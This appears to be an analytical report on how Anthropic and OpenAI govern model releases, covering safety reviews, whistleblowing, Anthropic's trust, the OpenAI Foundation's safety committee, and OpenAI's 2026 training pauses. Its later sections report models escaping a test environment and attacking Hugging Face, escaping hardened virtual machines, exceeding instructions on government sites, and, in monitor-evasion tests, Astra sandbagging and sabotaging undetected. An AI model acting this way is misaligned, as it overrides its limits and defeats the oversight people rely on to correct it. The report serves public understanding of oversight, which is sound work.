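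OpenAI requires a safety review of a trained model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that staff train and test the model in an isolated environment during research. Once they use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk.

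Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI staff test whether it tries to get around security restrictions. They replay records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave, and add the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version would have. Before public release, they run more tests and review the monitoring alerts raised during staff use. For the most capable models, they also bring in outside testers. OpenAI promises to stop training or delay a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

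OpenAI requires a review before it deploys a model internally, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports may cover that decision only afterwards. It is less clear how independent OpenAI's reviewers are of the people who built the model. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group examines these decisions only in some cases, and the board committee oversees the process.

### What other staff can do

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. The possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. Anthropic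 must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but can choose whether to tell the public.

AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that this channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and legal violations under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and AIWI interprets the channel as also open to research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because so much of the policy depends on judgement that an employee may not know whether they have seen a breach.

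Even so, an employee who thinks a release is dangerous may have no breach to report if the chief executive and the officer followed every step. This has become more likely since Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards is in many cases no longer a breach. Such an employee would probably do better to criticise the draft report, because that criticism goes to the board and the trust along with the decision.

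Reports about the most senior people are harder to handle. The policy requires that at least one board member receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. The other guaranteed recipient is an executive independent of the officer, but that executive may well work under the chief executive.

Anthropic also relies on many employees knowing what it leaves out of its public reports. At least 200 receive the final Risk Report in full, and its other regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic notes that those who see the full text can object if the public version omits something important. It would be hard to mislead the public quietly with 200 people able to notice. However, the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the people who receive the full report, and they receive it too late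 to influence the decision it supports.

If employees want to speak publicly, their contracts may matter as much as the reporting channel. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any clause it does use must also leave people free to reveal that the clause exists. Otherwise outsiders could mistake enforced silence for a lack of concerns. The promise covers criticism but doesn't mention confidentiality, so a former employee might be free to call a model unsafe but not to publish the test results that show it. Whistleblower laws may offer further protection.

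Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, according to 日本時事新聞. If people disagree about whether to publish it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group therefore has more formal authority over disclosing an incident than over releasing a model.

Staff may not use any of these rights if they fear losing their jobs. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside safety organisations as before. They wrote that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". This is one side's account, and the three acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even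 if OpenAI had good grounds for them. If employees don't know why the three were fired, the cautious ones will avoid anything that might have been the reason.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of relying on self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so sees the matter from the employees' side. Still, OpenAI's new procedure for training depends on people writing frank dissent reports about colleagues' projects, and they are unlikely to do so if they think they could be fired for it.

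### Whether an officer can restrain the chief executive

An officer who works under the chief executive can probably delay a decision and make a bad one embarrassing, but is unlikely to stop a chief executive who is determined to go ahead.

If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer refuses to approve a Risk Report, the chief executive could try to change the officer's mind, replace the officer or go ahead without approval. Going ahead would arguably breach the policy, and any employee who knew about it could report it. The board and the trust would also see the decision and the criticism of the report. An officer who resigned in protest could publicly explain why, at least in general terms. A chief executive who cares about the company's reputation with staff and regulators would want to avoid all this, which gives the officer some bargaining power.

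But the chief executive can also avoid such a dispute by influencing who gets the job. In most companies the chief executive has a large say in appointing, paying and dismissing senior staff, and Anthropic's policy does not require the board's consent to replace the officer. A formal veto could even lead the company to choose a worse officer. It might accept a cautious and knowledgeable adviser who can only persuade, but if the job comes with the power to block a model, it might prefer someone more accommodating, who would seldom see a reason to use that power. OpenAI's three veto-holders reduce this risk somewhat, since the company would have to choose accommodating people for all three posts.

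The officer may also agree with the chief executive. Both work from the same evidence, and both may believe that the company has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer. In that case, the second signature adds little, even if the officer is independent.

Safety measures can also be expensive enough to put the officer at odds with the rest of the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new controls add 20% computing overhead during development, and predicts that this will reduce profit margins. To get such measures adopted, the officer needs a chief executive who is willing to pay for them, or someone above the chief executive who will insist on them.

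The clearest known cases of formal intervention at OpenAI came from the Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the executives. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. This is only weak evidence that safety staff achieve less, because the public may never hear of a delay that staff recommend and leadership accepts, whereas Kolter's account came out because he was testifying.

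Anthropic could strengthen its Responsible Scaling Officer's position by changing its policy so that any disagreement between the officer and the chief executive goes to the board, and only the board can remove the officer. Neither rule would help much unless the directors were willing to side with the officer against the chief executive.

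## Boards, trusts and foundations that oversee the executives

Whether directors would side with a safety officer against the chief executive depends largely on who appointed them and who can remove them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, most or all of this power belongs to a body with a public mission rather than to ordinary stockholders. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors but cannot stop a model themselves. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release directly, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

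### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the general public could be harmed by an AI disaster but, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with AI companies over terms. It adds that even at a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can hold directors to account. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose legal purpose matches the company's mission.

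Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling its shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
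| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The two percentages apply only to the general vote, which decides most questions put to stockholders and fills three of the seven board seats. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust fills the other four under separate rights it has held since February. The founders' majority therefore lets them elect only three directors.

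The founders' single share gives them a narrow majority of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Out of 1,000 votes, it would have 501 and all the Class A shares together would have 499. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would let the other stockholders decide. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

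The listing changed who controls one of the three seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from October 2026, described the earlier arrangement. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors, who held preferred stock, elected Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created the investors' seat in 2023 so that they would always have a direct voice on the board. The founders' share now decides that seat too. This removes one source of commercial pressure on the board, but it gives the seat to a group that includes the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee.

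### What the trustees know and what they can do

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new members by majority vote and only have to notify a board committee in advance. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The executives therefore can't appoint allies to the trust or get rid of a difficult trustee by waiting for their term to end.

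Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called relying on so few people "a gamble of sorts" on their character in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He also said that the founders' part in choosing the trustees could raise doubts about their independence. This second concern has weakened, because only one of the original five, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026.

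The trustees normally see a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it, but their Class T share entitles them to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to block the action. An ordinary product release might not require this notice.

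The trustees of Anthropic's trust influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions, which is true at most indirectly. Even the board's role in a release is uncertain, since Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to leave such decisions to the board.

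In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This power can't stop a model either, but without it, trustees who doubt a Risk Report would have only the company's own account of the evidence, and few could redo the analysis. An external review would give them better grounds for pressing the board or replacing a director. But a review takes time, and a Risk Report may concern a model that is already in use.

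The trustees can also speak publicly. They wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series on the company's mission. A public objection from the trust would embarrass Anthropic, which points to the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The cover otherwise seems to rule out Mowshowitz's conclusion, because it excludes the trust's directors from the founders' 50.1% vote and gives employees' Class E stock a vote only on "certain limited matters".

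*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, describes one such exception. One of the trust's four seats is a "designated" seat. When the trust nominates someone for it, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

The trust has a majority of only one seat. It can fill three seats freely, and the founders can fill three. When the board splits along these lines, the designated director has the deciding vote, and the trust may be unable to replace that director if the committee and the employees object.

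Mowshowitz is therefore right on the most important point, that founders and employees together can deny the trust a reliable majority. They can't do more than that under this rule. The employees vote only if the nominating committee refuses to approve the trust's nominee, and the founders' special share doesn't give them control of that committee. A vote against the nominee also doesn't clearly let anyone else choose the director, since the trust could propose another candidate or the seat might stay empty.

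An employee vote could favour either side. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its reputation for safety and might back the trustees. But employees also tend to own stock in their company and feel loyal to its leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped force its board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive days after the board dismissed him. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar kind of dispute, though only over one seat.

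### If the trustees want a pause and the founders don't

Suppose Anthropic has finished training a model that the trustees consider too dangerous to release. The founders disagree, and the chief executive plans to release it. All seven board seats are filled.

The trustees can't order the chief executive to delay a release. They can explain their concerns to the directors, whose fiduciary duties require them to make up their own minds rather than simply follow the trust's instructions. If all four of the trust's directors are persuaded, the board votes 4–3 for a pause. It can then instruct the chief executive to delay the release and dismiss him if he refuses. The founders hold 501 of the 1,000 votes but can't undo this, because those votes don't fill the four seats held by the majority.

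If one of the trust's directors sides with the founders, the vote is 4–3 for release. The trustees can replace that director with someone who takes the danger more seriously. If the director holds one of the three unrestricted seats, the trust can do this alone, and the next vote should be 4–3 for a pause. If the director holds the designated seat, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the removal. The employees then decide, and if they back the director, the vote stays 4–3 for release.

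The trust's position in October 2026 was weaker than in this example because it had left one of its four seats vacant. Jay Kreps had stepped down from the board in May, and loops was still urging the trust to replace him five months later. With six directors, a vote that divided the trust's side from the other side would have tied 3–3. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, a vacancy could let a chief executive who wants to release a model decide the vote on releasing it.

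Even a full board may act too slowly. Finding a new director can take months, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a release without waiting for the board. The trust's power is probably more useful for influencing decisions in advance, because executives who know that the trustees can eventually replace a majority of the board have a reason to avoid a serious dispute with them.

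### Ending the trust

The founders or investors could also try to end the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), the trust now lasts until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it steps aside with the board's approval.

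This threshold is very high. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. He also reports that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall. At least a third of these are Class N shares held by Amazon (14.6% of the company), Google (13.4%) and Anthropic's own charitable fund (the 5% block). That leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own roughly 15%.

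If the 85% threshold applies to Class A, the founders would need the support of about four-fifths of the remaining shares to end the trust, and other investors could hardly end it without the founders. If Class N counts as well, Amazon and Google could together block an attempt to end it. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them if the rule counts ordinary shares. Their blocking power may shrink, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

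Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks investors need some way to remove a body like the trust. In a paper described by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, compare AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had contributed to large losses for investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

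Fried argues that Anthropic's trust is better designed because trustees who know that investors can remove them "can't go too far". On this view, the trustees might win a delay of some weeks but would back down before imposing a halt that badly damaged the company. This is reasonable, but Fried was speaking in June, before Anthropic published the S-1, and an 85% threshold makes removal a much weaker threat than a smaller supermajority would. The employee vote on the designated seat may now restrain the trustees more.

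A structure that protects investors from overcautious trustees also makes it harder for the trustees to stop a dangerous model. Fried's examples don't settle how to balance these risks, because he compares only three companies and a mistaken decision about an ice cream licence can't cause a catastrophe.

The trust may become more powerful over time. 凤凰网 reports that the founders can choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, and that their control ends sooner if too many of them leave. Ordinary stockholders would then decide who fills three of the board seats, while the trust would still choose the other four.

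### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's trust can choose only four of seven. Not For Private Gain says that only the foundation can appoint directors but doesn't say that only the foundation can remove them, so other stockholders may have some say in removals.

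The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the restructuring. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). These include the following:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
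- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission.
- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

The condition about the mission goes further than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, under which Anthropic's directors must balance safety against stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors must leave those interests out of safety decisions. A director could still sincerely argue that a fast release serves humanity, for instance by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do, but couldn't openly justify a dangerous release by citing the revenue.

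OpenAI's committee has more power over releases than it used to. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee shared the power to delay releases with the full board. Senior managers were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Under the 2025 terms, the committee can require a halt itself. A majority of its members could presumably stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors.

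The committee's power over training and internal deployment is less clear. Its remit covers the company's safety practices in both development and deployment, and it has the right to approve actions "relating to safety and security". But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has neither publicly explained how it interprets those words nor released the resolution that defines the committee's authority. The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, so whether it can stop work before release could depend on the resolution's unpublished wording.

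The committee has used its powers. It has formally requested a delay twice, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said OpenAI had not resisted. No one has published evidence this good about Anthropic's trust. Still, outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

Outsiders also don't know how much the committee learns when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain, however, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures that led up to the attack. The committee can halt only what it hears about, and the people who decide what to report to it work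 for the executives it oversees.

### Directors who oversee themselves

OpenAI's foundation has complete formal power over the company's board, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. If the committee wanted to halt a model and the company's directors resisted, the foundation could dismiss those directors. But to do so, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

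The attorneys general partly anticipated this. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board. Kolter met this condition from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that he would have "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information it receives about safety decisions. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had yet to name the other director after ten months. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet the requirement shortly before the deadline, since he sits on the foundation's board and only observes the company's.

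Two independent directors can raise objections and ask for documents, but they can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties to each. The training may help them recognise a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

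The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which is meant to pay for its charitable work. If a long halt reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would have about $20 billion less for that work. Its directors are supposed to disregard stockholders' returns when judging safety, but the foundation is a very large stockholder. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving its trust a share with no economic value.

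Fried doubts that the 2025 terms constrain the foundation's directors much more than the old structure did, and says that Altman chose the current board. He doesn't expect its members to do anything drastic soon, but the structure has to work for decades, and he worries that their successors may be less friendly to the company. For a pause commitment, a more immediate concern is that directors who get along well with the chief executive may be slow to use a power they clearly have.

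### Who can enforce OpenAI's terms

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main people who can hold OpenAI to the conditions on its restructuring. The California attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and the Delaware attorney general set out conditions in a statement that she did not object to the restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so someone who thinks OpenAI has broken a condition can complain to them but probably can't sue to enforce it. The foundation can also use its power over the company's board to enforce the conditions.

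In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain makes many complaints but mentions no enforcement action. It questions whether OpenAI considered only its mission before the Hugging Face attack and whether the committee has enough support, and it urges the attorneys general to pay attention to what the company discloses. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and a jury ruled against him in May 2026. But he sued before these terms existed, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether a court would enforce them.

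Some conditions would be much easier to enforce than others. An attorney general can check whether two directors serve only on the foundation's board. Proving that a director thought about revenue when approving a model would be far harder, since a careful director would give only safety reasons. The first yearly report, due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, could help if it described what the committee had reviewed and stopped.

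### What OpenAI's listing could change

A stock market listing gives a company a reason to rewrite its rules about control, because new investors want to know what they are buying and existing leaders want to protect their position. Anthropic's founders gained their 50.1% vote through such a rewrite, weeks after an earlier revision of the company's charter. OpenAI may soon go through the same process. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that OpenAI has confidentially filed paperwork for a listing, which Not For Private Gain expects in 2027 or sooner.

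In September, the Not For Private Gain campaign was still asking OpenAI to confirm that, after a listing, the foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors and the Safety and Security Committee would keep its contractual rights. The foundation holds its power through a special class of OpenAI stock called Class N (Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, carry almost no votes).

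Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if investors won't pay a good price for a company the foundation controls. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, so OpenAI couldn't properly make this one without her knowing. But notice is only useful if she is prepared to object, possibly while the company argues that a failed listing would leave it behind its rivals.

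### Control at Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have most of the votes through shares with extra voting power. Mark Zuckerberg has similar rights at Meta. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Stockholders elect these companies' directors, but one or two people can largely decide the result.

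As Meta's controlling stockholder, Zuckerberg could order a pause without persuading any trustees or worrying that investors would replace him. But if he wanted to release a model that his safety staff considered dangerous, a director who tried to stop him could expect to lose the next board election. Outside investors would have little power to help the director, and many might prefer the release.

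Anthropic's founders have comparable power over general votes and three board seats. The trust's four seats are the main difference between Anthropic and an ordinary founder-controlled company, so the rule about the designated seat is important. Fried counts only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. He notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to found AI companies, did not adopt such a structure.

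### Whether good governors need to understand AI safety

Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support this description. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. All four have serious experience, but none is best known for AI safety research, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise the trust is intended to have.

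The original trustees included Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic expects its board to make the major decisions and the trustees of its trust to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, so its case for the trust doesn't depend on trustees being able to assess models themselves. For example, trustees can make sure the company's leaders have good reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. Someone who has run a central bank or advised on national security may well be better at this than a machine learning researcher, because they have seen how institutions behave under pressure and may find it easier to stand up to a famous chief executive.

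This argument works best when the disagreement is about motives or priorities, and less well when the executives and the safety staff sincerely disagree about what test results mean. The trustees then have to decide whom to believe before they can decide whether to replace a director. They can request an external review, but they need to know enough to recognize when a reassuring Risk Report deserves one.

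OpenAI's committee has more technical knowledge at the top. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, has joined the wider foundation board. When OpenAI announced the committee's membership in 2024, the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. That is a sensible mix for a committee that has to judge both evidence and people.

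The committee's members are part-time, while the company they oversee runs tests continuously and can produce far more evidence than a few directors can read. A small technical staff that answered only to the committee would probably help more than another distinguished member. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anyone for this work, although it had hired several people to help make grants.

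## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, first after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September. Between the two pauses, it found that its Astra model might have reached the level at which its framework called for a halt. These events had different causes, and the framework covered Astra's case much more fully than the attack.

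### The pause after the Hugging Face attack

The July attack began during internal cybersecurity tests, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the model that escaped wasn't being monitored because, according to OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

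OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

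OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During this stage of training, a model often runs code and uses tools to attempt tasks, so it can cause some of the same damage as a finished model. During the pause, the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked its own defences to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more jobs. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

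The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. OpenAI described it in the past tense but gave no start or end date, and news outlets differed on the timing. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training, while the Associated Press later placed the pause in July.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI set these requirements itself and judged whether it had met them. In its posts that August and September, it did not name any test the run had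 to pass.

The total cost is unknown. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. This expense is lasting, but it is a smaller share of the company's total computing. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the value of two weeks' lost training.

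### What the Critical level required of Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. Work that met the controls could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, and an official told Axios the delay was voluntary.

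Two sets of restrictions now applied to Astra, for different reasons (Fortune, 2026). Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but the two-week pause covered some of its training because the attack had exposed weaknesses in the systems OpenAI used to train all its new models. The controls announced on 7 August applied because of what Astra itself might be able to do.

The halt clause in the 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the framework also required safeguards during development, so work could continue only if OpenAI had also put them in place for that work.

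Whether OpenAI complied is debatable. It never announced a complete halt to Astra's development, and some Astra training and testing continued in August under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the halt clause applied only to a model that had reached the threshold, and that in August it had said only that Astra might have. The framework required additional safeguards, but no halt, for a model that OpenAI only forecast would reach the Critical level. OpenAI could also argue that the new controls were the standard it had to specify, in which case the obligation to halt ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI didn't explain in its posts on Astra which interpretation it was using.

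OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, on 1 September, it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly acknowledged having a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation the halt clause was written for.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, though it did not promise to do so. The update was still under way in August 2026, so its staff were working out the rules for a Critical model while they were building one.

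### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI based its Critical finding partly on expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. To justify the release, OpenAI had to address both the danger that someone would use Astra for an attack and the danger that Astra would carry one out on its own.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through a programme for defenders.

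OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack and surrounded them with security systems as bait, which a model might try to break into instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. As a second layer of protection, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

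OpenAI disclosed a weakness in this second layer when it released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests where it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer restrictions than Sol.

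That is a reasonable reply, but it means Astra's safety depends more on its good behaviour and less on OpenAI's ability to catch bad behaviour. The evidence for good behaviour also comes largely from tests, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

The published results are good evidence that Astra was better behaved and harder to misuse than Sol. It is less clear whether they showed that Astra was safe enough, because the framework required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Astra was also much more capable of causing harm. OpenAI released the model four weeks after first concluding that it might be Critical.

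### The September halt

OpenAI paused for a second time seventeen days after releasing Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was triggered by a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. Stopping evaluation made sense because the Hugging Face attack had begun in a test. The pause apparently didn't cover finished models that customers were already using.

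OpenAI announced the halt on Friday 25 September, five days after it began and nearly halfway through, according to dates OpenAI gave later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that the decision came "just hours after" OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Given the later dates, only the announcement can have followed that disclosure. Readers could easily have concluded that the incidents were the reason for the halt. The incidents apparently exposed no nonpublic information, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), though OpenAI was worried enough to warn the agencies involved.

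OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. As in August, the condition depended on the company's own confidence. On 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for training, but it was still putting them into practice, so it is unclear whether the runs that restarted on 1 October had to meet them.

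OpenAI gave more detail on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had built offline environments for training and testing, and had used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software compartments meant to contain a program), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Finding such flaws in a deliberate test is much better than finding them during an ordinary training run, but the results also show how hard it is to be confident that a strong model can't escape.

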